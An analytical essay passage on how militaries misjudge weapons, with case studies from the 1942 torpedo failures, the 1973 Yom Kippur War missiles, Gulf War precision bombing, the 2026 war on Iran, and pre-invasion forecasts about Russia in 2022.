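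None of these faults started a war. Japan attacked the United States regardless of the condition of American torpedoes, and Russia had invaded Ukraine before any Excalibur reached the front. The cases support the optimism thesis only by suggesting how easily a false belief about a weapon could survive in peacetime, when a general staff has no battles to learn from, since one about a torpedo survived many months of failure in war. They do not show that such a belief would change a cabinet's decision.

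Officers could keep believing that the torpedo worked because each failure, taken alone, had a more likely explanation than a defect. Suppose an officer in 1942 thinks there is a 1% chance that the torpedo is defective and a 10% chance that any given captain is incompetent, and that either would fully explain a patrol without a hit. After one such patrol, the captain is ten times more likely to be at fault than the torpedo. After two patrols under different captains, the explanations are equally likely, since the chance that both captains are incompetent is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. After three, the torpedo is ten times more likely to be at fault. But an officer who judges each patrol separately will blame the captain every time.

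Missing records had a similar effect. Without recorders, the Army could neither prove nor disprove its claims for the Patriot. In the Pacific, captains who secretly switched off the magnetic trigger improved their chances. But if they concealed the change in their reports, any ship they then sank would have counted on paper as a success for the exploder.

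## Why did missiles that Israel knew about surprise it in 1973?

In 1973 Israel underestimated its enemies' weapons, the opposite of the mistake the US Navy had made about its own submarines' weapon in 1942. Shortly before 2 p.m. on 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights to retake land Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. Both relied on Soviet-made missiles to hold off Israeli tanks and aircraft. Israel recovered within days and had cut off an Egyptian army by the ceasefire of 24 October, but it lost 2,688 soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*.

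Israel knew much of the Egyptian plan in advance. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) reports that by the end of 1971 the Israelis knew how the crossing would work. That December they watched Egyptian troops practise cutting through a sand wall with water hoses. Israel had built such a wall along the canal and expected it to hold up heavy equipment for six to eight hours. During the 1973 crossing, the hoses cut through it in two or three hours in the northern sector.

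Haim Bar-Lev, a former Israeli chief of staff, distinguished between surprise about an attack's time, place and method, and thought the Arabs had surprised Israel only about the time. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, replies that Israel arguably suffered all three.

### How the missiles worked together

The Sagger was an anti-tank missile small enough for infantry to carry. A soldier steered it to its target through a thin wire that trailed behind it. Its range was about 3,000 metres, as far as Israeli tank guns could fire effectively, but it took 20 to 30 seconds to fly that far and could not hit anything very close. Egyptian crews began firing Saggers at the longest range and continued until the tanks were too close. By then the tanks were within the few hundred metres covered by the RPG-7, an unguided rocket fired from the shoulder. Group 73 Historians'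 *Egyptian infantry weapons 1967*, an Egyptian account, explains that the army chose infantry missiles because it accepted that Israel's tanks were better than its own.

The air defences overlapped in a similar way. The SA-6 missile travelled on tracked vehicles and threatened aircraft at low and medium heights. A pilot who dived to escape it came within range of the SA-7, which one soldier could fire from his shoulder, and the ZSU-23-4, an armoured vehicle with four radar-aimed guns. Older SA-2 and SA-3 missiles covered greater heights. The radars used so many frequencies that no fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all. Israel had learned to jam the SA-2 and SA-3, but it had no jammer for the SA-6, which had never been in combat.

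Anti-tank missiles like the Sagger had already been used in some fighting. According to WeaponsMan, a blog on military weapons, Soviet-made ones appeared in Vietnam in 1972 but had only a local effect. Israel had owned a French wire-guided missile, the SS-11, but seems to have retired it before the war, and the CIA could find no good reason why. But nobody had yet seen an army use such missiles by the hundred, with rockets and air defences to protect the men who fired them.

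### What each side learned from 1967

In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in one morning, and Israeli tanks then drove straight at Egyptian positions without support. Many Egyptian infantrymen ran because they had few weapons that could stop a tank at close range. Israeli commanders concluded that their methods needed little change. Gawrych observes in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that armies often reform more readily after a costly defeat than after a decisive victory. The Israelis spent most of their defence money on aircraft and quadrupled the weight of bombs the air force could carry. HistoryNet notes that they also cut their field artillery because they expected aircraft to do its work.

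The Egyptians drew more useful lessons. They saw that they needed a way for less skilled troops to stop tanks at long range, and that they had to keep Israeli aircraft away. They also noticed that their soldiers fought best from prepared positions.

Egypt began the War of Attrition along the canal in 1969. Israeli aircraft virtually destroyed Egypt's air defences, so the Soviet Union sent about 30 battalions of SA-3 missiles and five squadrons of fighters with Soviet pilots. Egypt then used the ceasefire of August 1970 to install missiles near the canal. Israel could see this war as proof that its air force could defeat missiles, although the system it had beaten was much weaker than the one Egypt now had. By October 1973, about 60 missile units and more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns protected the canal front, and the missiles could reach at least 15 nautical miles into Sinai.

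### The "concept"

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, blamed military intelligence for holding on to what it called "the conception" (usually "the concept" in English). This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) adds that Egypt was thought to be waiting for Scud missiles. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* describes the belief more broadly, as an assumption that Arab states would not start a war they could not win.

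The concept was partly a mistake about weapons. It implied that Egypt could counter the Israeli air force only by bombing its bases. But anti-aircraft missiles along the canal could also counter it, as long as Egypt wanted only a strip of land within their range.

Eliyahu Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves. The army relied on this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular troops alone. At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira warned that war would begin at 6 p.m. It began at 2 p.m., which left nine and a half hours for a mobilisation that needed at least a day.

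Historians have disputed the commission's account. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, argued in The Middle East Journal that leaders put too much faith in a secret technology, the "special means of collection". Quoted by Aderet (2023), he blames the intelligence failure on Zeira rather than the whole system. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* denies there was any dogma and describes the concept as a flexible working assumption. That is hard to reconcile with the commission's evidence that analysts explained away an unprecedented build-up on both fronts as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. The commission's interim report covered warning and readiness, so it contained little about the missiles themselves.

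### An air plan that needed time

The Israeli air force knew where most of the Egyptian batteries were and had a plan to destroy them. The air force's planners, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*, assumed they would have time to do this at the start of a war, before aircraft had to help the army. A first strike would have given them that time, but the government refused to allow one on the morning of 6 October. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) cites an Israeli General Staff study that criticises the plans themselves for ignoring major changes in Egypt.

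On 7 October the air force began the operation anyway. Wikiwand's *Operation Tagar* describes a plan to hit every battery on the Egyptian front with unguided bombs. The first wave attacked air bases and lost two aircraft. Commanders cancelled the rest because Syrian tanks were breaking through on the Golan, and sent the air force against the Syrian missiles instead. Israel lost six jets in that hurried strike and destroyed one battery, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Air Force*.

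For the next few days Israeli pilots flew over missiles they had expected to destroy first. On the Egyptian front they lost 32 aircraft in the first 1,897 sorties, or 1.69%, mostly while trying to cut the bridges over the canal. At that rate, a pilot who flew 30 sorties would have had only a 60% chance of completing them all without losing his aircraft. After 10 October, when the air force stopped attacking the bridges, the rate fell to 0.29%, which raises that chance to 92%. Losses were heavier over Syria, where the Israeli army's situation was desperate and pilots had to take more risks.

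Israel lost 109 aircraft in the war, 81 of them to ground defences. The larger missiles shot down 40 and guns 31. The CIA calculated that the loss rate on the Egyptian front was less than half that of 1967, when Egypt had far fewer missiles and guns. Although the new system failed by that measure, its purpose was to protect the army below. To stay out of reach of the guns and have time to dodge an SA-6, pilots flew above 10,000 feet, where their bombing was much less accurate. They almost never used napalm or strafed troops, because both required a long, low approach. Egyptian columns waiting in traffic jams at the bridges, an ideal target in 1967, often escaped attack.

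### Tanks against massed missiles

The army had counted on those aircraft as its "flying artillery". Israel had about 250 tanks in Sinai on 6 October (the CIA also gives 293), but only 50 to 60 heavy guns facing the canal. Fewer than 600 soldiers held the forts along the bank, known as the Bar-Lev Line. When the Egyptians surrounded the forts, small groups of tanks drove out to rescue the soldiers inside. The Egyptians knew that Israeli doctrine forbade leaving wounded or dead soldiers behind, and had set ambushes on the way. Within 24 hours, 150 to 160 tanks were out of action, though crews repaired many of them. One brigade was down from 50 tanks to 11 by the next morning.

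Israeli commanders had information about the Sagger but had not changed their tactics. A simple calculation suggests why the number of missiles mattered so much. If each missile has a 10% chance of hitting, a tank that faces one has a 90% chance of escaping, and a crew that hears of such a weapon could reasonably decide to keep charging. Against ten missiles, the tank's chance of escaping falls to 35%. A tank crossing 3,000 metres at 30 kilometres an hour takes six minutes, so even one well-supplied operator could fire several times. A crew also can't spoil the aim of ten operators by shooting at them, as it can with one.

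On 8 October a newly arrived reserve division under Avraham Adan attacked towards the canal, apparently to seize a bridge. Its tanks made good progress in the morning, but in the afternoon the Egyptians drove them back with the heaviest anti-tank missile fire of the war. One battalion ran into an ambush and lost nearly all its tanks, and its captured commander appeared on Egyptian television. By the next day, only 300 of the about 700 tanks Israel had sent to Sinai were fit to fight.

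Writers still disagree about how much of this to blame on the late warning. Bar-Joseph, in *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws*, links the army's poor deployment to the missing warning, and Mosaic's *No Surprise, Surprise Was Indeed the Key Element* (2023) also treats surprise as the main cause of the early failures. According to The Algemeiner, the first battles in Sinai might have gone no better, and perhaps worse, with the army fully deployed. The defeat of 8 October supports both views. The Egyptians had been across the canal for two days by then, so the timing of their attack can't explain why the tanks charged missiles without proper support. But Adan's division lacked its artillery partly because the mobilisation was rushed.

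Missiles destroyed fewer tanks than these first days suggested. The CIA found that tank fire had hit at least 75% of the Israeli tanks destroyed in the war. In a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, Sagger missiles had definitely destroyed 8 and possibly another 18, and 11 more had been hit several times. Even if Saggers destroyed all the doubtful ones, they accounted for less than a third of the sample. The sample probably understates the missile's effect, because it leaves out tanks that Egypt captured or Israel repaired. The CIA still considered anti-tank missiles the main cause of Israeli losses in Sinai during the first two or three days.

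### Aims within reach of the missiles

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock that left Israel in possession of Sinai. He did not expect to reconquer the territory by force. His army planned to take a strip about ten kilometres deep, dig in under the cover of its missiles and let the Israelis attack. Egyptian commanders judged both their weapons and their troops well. They doubted that their soldiers could improvise, so they had them rehearse the crossing many times.

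Syria had much the same missiles as Egypt but tried to retake the whole Golan at once, with tanks in front and too little infantry behind. It sent about 950 tanks against 181 Israeli tanks. The Israelis stopped the attack within 24 hours and defeated it within 72. As Biddle's argument would suggest, the Egyptian and Syrian armies got different results from similar equipment when they used it differently.

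False optimism about weapons therefore explains little about Egypt's decision to attack. Israel made the clearer error. Secrecy did not cause all of that error, since the Egyptians had trained in full view of the Israeli forts. Of the reasons Fearon gives for conflicting estimates, honest disagreement about new technology and tactics fits Israel's error better than private information does. Israel's leaders might have offered more before the war if they had understood how much they could lose by holding the canal, but they also had other reasons for keeping Sinai.

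On 14 October, tanks from two Egyptian armoured divisions that had crossed the canal advanced towards the Sinai passes, away from the densest missile cover and the prepared anti-tank positions. The CIA could not determine whether this was the next stage of Egypt's plan or an attempt to help Syria. Egypt lost more than 200 tanks in a day, and Israel lost very few. In the sector with the heaviest losses, Israeli tanks did nearly all the damage, although accounts of the battle often stress Egypt's missing air cover. By attacking, Egypt had given up the advantage of defence on the ground as well as some of its protection from the air.

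### How Israel adapted, and what others concluded

Israeli crews began to change their methods within days. One tank in each group watched for launches and warned the others to take cover. Crews fired at the launch point, because an operator who flinched lost control of his missile. They also fired at likely hiding places, but that wasted ammunition. The best answer was the old method of sending infantry with the tanks to deal with the missile teams. From 8 October, the tanks in Sinai also mostly waited for the Egyptians to attack, then shot at them from long range.

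On the night of 15 October Israeli forces began crossing the canal. Their tanks and guns destroyed missile batteries on the far bank, which let the air force support the army properly again. This reversed the roles of 1967, when aircraft had cleared the way for the tanks.

The Israeli navy had adapted to missiles before the war. In 1967 Egyptian boats had fired four Soviet Styx missiles at the destroyer Elath, and three hit and sank her. The navy responded with small missile boats and practised decoying the Styx with clouds of metal strips that reflected radar. In 1973 the Arab navies fired about 50 missiles and hit nothing. Israeli tank crews had no such shock from the Sagger before October.

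After the war many observers announced that the missile had made the tank obsolete. They were generalising from a few days in which the Israelis had used tanks badly, much as German generals had done from a few weeks in France in 1940. The CIA rejected the claim, and Israel went on to build a new tank, the Merkava. But the CIA was also confident that no large modern army would again send unsupported tanks against massed infantry. On New Year's Eve 1994, Russia sent armoured columns into Grozny with too little infantry to protect them, and Chechen fighters with RPG-7s destroyed much of a brigade.

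## Do precision weapons make wars short? From the Gulf War to Iran

Analysts who tried to predict American losses in the 1991 Gulf War used Israel's wars as a guide, and all their published forecasts were far too high. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks, with the main ground campaign taking only the last 100 hours. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts the coalition's losses at 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. The best forecast was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by more than ten. After this surprise, many Americans went to the other extreme and concluded that precision munitions had made wars quick, with few losses.

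### The bombs of 1991

A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft shines on the target. Texas Instruments advertised its most advanced guidance kit as "one target, one bomb", and Pentagon officials repeated the phrase. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared such claims with wartime records. Guided weapons made up 8% of the munitions but about 84% of the cost. In a sample of 20 targets attacked with the most advanced laser-guided bombs, crews dropped at least two on each target and four on average. The first bomb may still have hit, since a crew may drop a second without waiting to find out. But a planner who allowed one bomb per target would have had too few.

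The Pentagon also reported that 80% of the bombs dropped by the F-117, a stealth aircraft, had hit. GAO put the chance of a hit from a planned F-117 strike at 41% to 60%. Much of the gap arises because the Pentagon counted bombs dropped, while GAO counted planned strikes. Because of weather and other problems, the aircraft released its bomb on only about 75% of planned strikes, so an 80% hit rate for bombs dropped becomes 60% for planned strikes. About a third of the reported hits also lacked support in the records or conflicted with them, and excluding those hits lowers the figure to about 40%. Even if the Pentagon's figure was right for bombs dropped, it could mislead anyone using it to estimate how many missions to fly.

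Cloud, smoke and dust interfered with the lasers and sensors. Crews made this worse by flying high to avoid anti-aircraft guns, though that kept their losses very low. The bombing shut down Iraq's electricity grid and damaged up to 80% of its oil-refining capacity. But it produced no confirmed kills of mobile Scud launchers, and more than 70% of the tanks in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, were intact when the ground attack began. After 38 days of bombing, the coalition still had to send in its army to force Iraq out of Kuwait, which some planners had hoped bombing alone would do.

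The auditors had damage assessments for only 357 of 862 strategic targets, so their evidence has large gaps too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* criticized their 1996 summary for giving the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had done no better than older, cheaper weapons. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, but its criticism has some merit, because GAO accepted in the full report that small targets needed far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones. More usefully, GAO warned that conditions had favored the coalition, which had nearly six months to prepare. The terrain and climate mostly suited air attack, and Iraq did almost no jamming and put up hardly any fighters, so the war didn't show how the weapons would perform against an enemy who adapted.

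### Why so few attackers died

About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and at least 600 of them fought, so Biddle did not think the bombing explained the low losses. He studied the battle of 73 Easting, in which American armoured cavalry attacked a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. One American troop with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Americans had thermal sights, which could find targets through the blowing sand by detecting their heat.

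The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had parked their tanks above ground behind heaps of loose sand, which stopped no shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Their forward posts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were outside their tanks when the shooting started. Biddle used a computer simulation of the battle to change one condition at a time:

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
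|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in properly, but without warning | 5 |
| Iraqi crews warned, but tanks poorly dug in | About 2 |
| Neither Iraqi mistake | Almost 50 |
| Both mistakes, but no American thermal sights | 16 |
| Both mistakes, but neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Both mistakes and all the technology, but a straggling American advance | More than 25 |

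With both mistakes corrected, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles despite having all their technology. Correcting just one saved hardly any Iraqi tanks. These results fit Biddle's later argument in *Military Power* that deadlier weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. He therefore expected the results of later wars to vary more, with no general trend towards quick victories.

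This is a simulation of one battle, and the "neither mistake" case assumes Iraqi crews as skilled as Americans, which was never likely. Four analysts challenged the argument in 1997, including Daryl Press, who held that either American skill or American technology would have been enough without the other. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Press's example of skill without advanced equipment was a battle in which US Marines were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking. In Press's other example, Iraqi gunners shot badly and still destroyed four of the supposedly almost invulnerable American tanks. The two men were partly answering different questions, because Press was explaining why Iraq's losses were so heavy and Biddle was explaining why the winners' losses were so low. Press's argument could reassure a government worried about defeat, but a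 government that expected few losses needed to know how many mistakes its next enemy would make.

### From one victory to a theory

Rochlin and Demchak describe how analysts and pundits rushed to publish lessons from the Gulf War, and how "high tech" systems won wide praise because casualties were low. Many American strategists began to speak of a "revolution in military affairs", in which precise strikes and better information would replace the slow destruction of armies. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds the same idea behind the lessons the Chinese army drew from the war.

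Harlan Ullman and James Wade's 1996 book *Shock and Awe* gave the hope of quick victory its best-known name. They proposed hitting an enemy so fast, and in so many places, that he would lose the will and the ability to resist. Douhet had promised much the same in 1921, but through terror and heavy bombing rather than accuracy and speed.

The theory makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the bombs will destroy their targets, and the second is that the enemy's government will then give in. If better bombs raise the chance of destroying the targets from 50% to 90%, but the chance that the government then gives in stays at 20%, the chance of success rises only from 10% to 18%. Tests on a range, and even the results of the 1991 Gulf War, provide evidence mainly about the first claim.

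In the summer of 2002, the Pentagon spent $250 million on a war game called Millennium Challenge. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* describes how Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded an imaginary Gulf state resembling Iran. The American side sent him an ultimatum that ended with a demand for unconditional surrender. He attacked first, with cruise missiles and swarms of explosive speedboats, and sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier. He sent orders by courier and signal lamp, so the American side had few radio messages to intercept.

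The organisers refloated the fleet and continued, which was defensible because they had assembled thousands of people and stopping would have wasted the remaining days. What they did next is harder to defend. When Van Riper's freedom to improvise became inconvenient, they removed it by telling him to switch on his air-defence radars so that the other side could bomb them, and by forbidding his troops to shoot at approaching aircraft. He stepped down and wrote that the result was "preordained".

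### Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 with a much smaller force than in 1991. About two-thirds of its bombs and missiles were now guided, many of them by satellite, so cloud no longer mattered much. In February the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had said the war might last six days or six weeks and that he doubted it would last six months. Baghdad fell in three weeks, so his forecast was right for the war against the Iraqi army.

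General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, had told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called this "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war. But precision weapons reduce only the number of troops needed to win. A small force with guided bombs can destroy a tank division, but it can't guard every arms depot, ministry and border crossing. Looters emptied many of the depots and ministries, an insurgency followed, and American troops stayed until the end of 2011, with nearly 4,500 of them killed.

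This was an illusion of cheap war, in Van Evera's terms, and faith in the new weapons contributed to it. Other errors, including the decision to disband the Iraqi army, made the occupation harder. The administration's stated reason for invading was its mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. An honest estimate of the occupation would have made the war harder to sell to Congress and the public, but it might not have changed the president's mind.

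Israel also relied on air power at first when it went to war in Lebanon in July 2006, after Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia armed by Iran, captured two Israeli soldiers. The Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, came from the air force. On the first night his aircraft destroyed many of Hezbollah's longer-range rockets, which Israeli intelligence had already located. But Hezbollah also had thousands of short-range rockets, and a few men could hide one, fire it and leave within minutes. It launched about 4,000 rockets in 34 days and was still firing heavily on the last full day of the war. Israel sent in ground troops late and with little preparation, and it did not recover the two soldiers by force. An official inquiry criticised the government for going to war without a detailed plan. Israeli defenders of the war point out that the border was mostly quiet for the next 17 years, so the bombing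 may have deterred Hezbollah without disarming it.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Just Security, Oman's foreign minister had announced the day before that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium, and the two sides expected to resume talks on 2 March. President Donald Trump said he wanted to eliminate Iran's ballistic missiles, "annihilate" its navy, end its support for allied militias and make sure it never got a nuclear weapon. A few days later he demanded unconditional surrender. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank critical of the war, says analysts encouraged him by promising that an air war would be "sharp and short".

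The opening was a success by the usual measures. Just Security counts more than a thousand strike sorties in the first 24 hours, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites claims of more than 1,000 targets struck. The two figures are not interchangeable, since one aircraft can hit several targets. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within days and destroyed most of its conventional navy before it could leave port. But the government did not fall. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and 31 provincial commands of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, already had authority to launch weapons without asking Tehran.

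Iran attacked all six Arab states of the Gulf on the first day. In November the head of their regional council said more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones had hit member states during the war. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Monica Toft, a scholar of international security, explains that a few strikes by cheap drones near the strait were enough to close it. Insurers and shipping companies decided the passage was unsafe, and tanker traffic stopped almost completely. Iran later let selected ships through and charged some of them a toll. Oil prices rose above $100 a barrel.

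American stocks of expensive weapons shrank quickly. In the first two months the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, but it could make only a few hundred a year. At 300 a year, replacing them would take nearly three years. GAO had advised the Pentagon in 1996 to reconsider its growing reliance on guided weapons, and warned in 1997 that an air force dependent on costly munitions would own fewer of them.

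The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, but talks in Islamabad failed and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. They signed a memorandum in June, and RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reports an agreement to stop attacking each other and let ships through the strait. The arrangement soon broke down over who controlled the strait. In July Iran was again striking countries that host American bases, and Iranian authorities said that American forces had hit 95 places in ten days. La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026) reports that the memorandum expired in August and that Iran then set seven conditions for further talks.

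Accounts of the autumn negotiations differ. On 2 November the Iranian foreign ministry said messages were still passing through mediators, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end with no breakthrough* (2026). Two weeks later an Iranian parliamentary spokesman said there was nothing left to discuss, though he did not speak for the government. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that on 1 December Qatar was still trying to restart the talks, the American blockade continued, and the US Navy was helping tankers through a strait where Iran said ships were hitting mines.

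### What the warnings covered

Ewers and Tabatabai write in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that American plans for a war with Iran always allowed for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and that officials had tested such scenarios for decades. Yet Chris Murphy, an opposition senator, said after a secret briefing that the administration had no plan for reopening it. Before the war, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had played down the risk to oil supplies because prices had barely moved during Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025.

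Ewers and Tabatabai admit that analysts were also wrong to expect Iran to spare Gulf states that stayed out of the fighting and to close the strait only as a last resort. The militias allied with Iran did much less than American experts had feared. Millennium Challenge was a less exact forecast of the 2026 war than Just Security claims. In the game, Van Riper struck first and sank a fleet, whereas in 2026 the Americans and Israelis struck first and Iran lost most of its navy. The game was a better guide to how an enemy with dispersed forces and few radio messages could keep fighting.

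### An error about air power or about Iran?

In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, John Arquilla blames faith in strategic bombing, now assisted by artificial intelligence. Air Force generals and Pentagon officials told him they hoped AI would finally make bombing decisive, because software can sort information and propose targets much faster than people can. He says American forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, and that the pace contributed to mistakes such as the bombing of a school. *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026) had made the same case in April.

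He lists many earlier disappointments, but he exaggerates. He claims that bombing did little to help the ground forces in 1991, but in Biddle's simulation American losses rose from 16 vehicles to 40 when the Americans lost control of the air as well as their thermal sights. His conversations show what some officers hoped AI would do, but they don't show that Trump went to war because of it. RUSI's article argues that much of the public discussion misunderstands how AI was used in the strikes.

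Ewers and Tabatabai argue that the White House misjudged Iran's government. In their view, the administration seems to have assumed that killing the top leaders would bring down a state whose military and clerical institutions exist to survive such a blow. It may also have expected Iran to respond as mildly as it had in June 2025, or after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. Toft points as well to the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026, which captured the country's president with little loss, and calls clean victories "dangerous teachers". Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran had deliberately held back in 2024 and 2025 while it studied Israeli and American defences. That may credit Tehran with too much foresight, since a government that thinks its survival is at stake will use weapons it had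 kept in reserve, whether or not it planned to.

The evidence favours Ewers, Tabatabai and Toft. The bombs mostly reached their targets, and by 2026 precision munitions had been used in combat for several decades, so they were no longer untested. AI targeting had a much shorter record, but even if it had been perfect, Washington would not have known from it whether Iran would surrender. Still, Arquilla has part of the explanation. A president who expects to win from the air, with few American dead, has less reason to ask what the enemy will do next. False optimism about Iran would have mattered less if an attack had required an invasion.

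The administration denies that the war failed. Trump repeatedly said that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's missile force, although Chatham House notes that Iran was still firing missiles at several countries in July. A US official quoted in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) said that economic pressure was "devastating Iran" and had made major combat unnecessary. There is some support for this. Iran's currency fell to record lows in July, and Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator, thinks Iran cannot endure the blockade indefinitely, though he expects Iran to escalate before it gives in. But the official was crediting the blockade, which works more slowly than the bombing was supposed to. Western officials also said that much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably deep inside a mountain, and Iran was refusing to admit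 inspectors.

Khaleej Times also reports that Trump had held off further bombing because others had persuaded him that it would not change the outcome and might bring Iranian attacks on Gulf energy plants. Arutz Sheva's *יו"ר הפרלמנט האיראני* reports that he told an interviewer he was inclined to launch another broad campaign after the start of 2027 without a deal. If the first report is right, by November he had lost much of his confidence that bombing would quickly achieve his political aims, but he had not become much more willing to settle on terms that Iran would accept.

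## Was the error about Russia in 2022 an error about weapons?

Four years before the attack on Iran, Russia also began a war that it expected to finish quickly. It invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south on 24 February 2022, and about five weeks later it was withdrawing from around Kyiv. Most outsiders had also expected Russia to win, but they mainly overrated Russian forces and equipment, while the Kremlin mainly underrated Ukrainian resistance. Only the Kremlin's error could have helped to cause the invasion, though the outsiders' error affected how well armed Ukraine was when it began.

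### What observers saw before the invasion

Russia defeated Georgia in 2008 but fought badly, and its defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, began a large military reform. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, describe the changes that impressed Western analysts. Russia hired more contract soldiers to reduce its reliance on conscripts. It reorganised much of its army into battalion tactical groups, small infantry battalions with tanks and artillery attached. It also bought new aircraft, such as the Su-34 bomber, and Kalibr cruise missiles for its ships and submarines. One analyst told British MPs that Russia might lead the world in electronic warfare, which includes jamming radios, radar and GPS.

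In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new strategic weapons in a televised speech. Most were nuclear, among them a heavy intercontinental missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. The one that mattered in Ukraine was the Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that could also carry a conventional warhead. Putin said it could get past any existing air defence. Russia paraded a new tank, the T-14, in 2015, but the tanks that crossed the border in 2022 were modernised Soviet models.

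The campaign in Syria, which began in 2015, seemed to show that the reforms had worked. According to a RAND commentary from January 2022, quoted by Cohen and O'Brien, 92% of Russian air force pilots had recent combat experience there, but they had little experience of flying through hostile air defences. Syrian rebels had no aircraft and few weapons that could reach a high-flying bomber, so the new bombers were still untested. Russia also flew only 70–80 sorties a day over Syria, according to Cohen and O'Brien, compared with 200–300 a day at the start of the invasion, according to Wavell Room (2023), a British military website.

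Syria was an even poorer test of the army, because Syrians did most of the fighting on the ground. *Armies and Autocrats*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that Russia's operations against weak opponents in Georgia, Crimea and Syria showed nothing about how it would do in a land war with a determined, well-armed enemy.

### The forecasts

Two weeks before the invasion, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Senator Angus King later said that officials had told senators they expected Kyiv to last three days and Ukraine two weeks. Some published forecasts were bolder, including one analyst's view that Russia could devastate the Ukrainian army in the east in 30 to 40 minutes.

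Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 pieces of analysis and found that nearly all specialists on the Russian military expected a quick Russian victory. They estimate that 10 to 20 people dominated the discussion. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that looked at a possible war from Ukraine's side. Analysts often mentioned Ukrainian corruption but hardly ever Russian corruption, and few examined how Russia would supply its troops.

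The historian Hew Strachan, in a foreword to the study that National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 4.4* (2024) reprints, partly blames the habit of starting with national totals of men and equipment. His totals look very different from the forces that were near the border or available to defend Ukraine:

| | National totals | Forces available in early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian and Ukrainian troops | 900,000 and 209,000 (4.3 to 1) | About 175,000 and 150,000 (1.2 to 1) |
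| Russian and Ukrainian combat aircraft | 1,857 and 160 (11.6 to 1) | Over 300 and about 80 (about 4 to 1) |

Attackers can still concentrate their troops. A RUSI study of November 2022, which used Ukrainian staff records, put Russia's advantage in troops north of Kyiv at 12 to 1. The attack there failed anyway, so a better count of troops would not have been enough to predict the result.

War games had led to the same conclusion as the forecasts. In 2017 RAND assumed that Russia could attack the Baltic states with about 27 battalions against 12 lighter NATO ones, and found that NATO would lose. In a game like this, the designers assume how good the battalions are. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), RAND's own review, recommends that designers explain their assumptions clearly to anyone who will draw lessons from a game.

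### The specialists' reply

In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, Renz (2023) rejects the charge against her fellow specialists. She argues that politicians, generals and pundits portrayed Russia as almost unbeatable after it seized Crimea in 2014, partly because they had ignored its army for two decades. As late as January 2014, a NATO college held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?"

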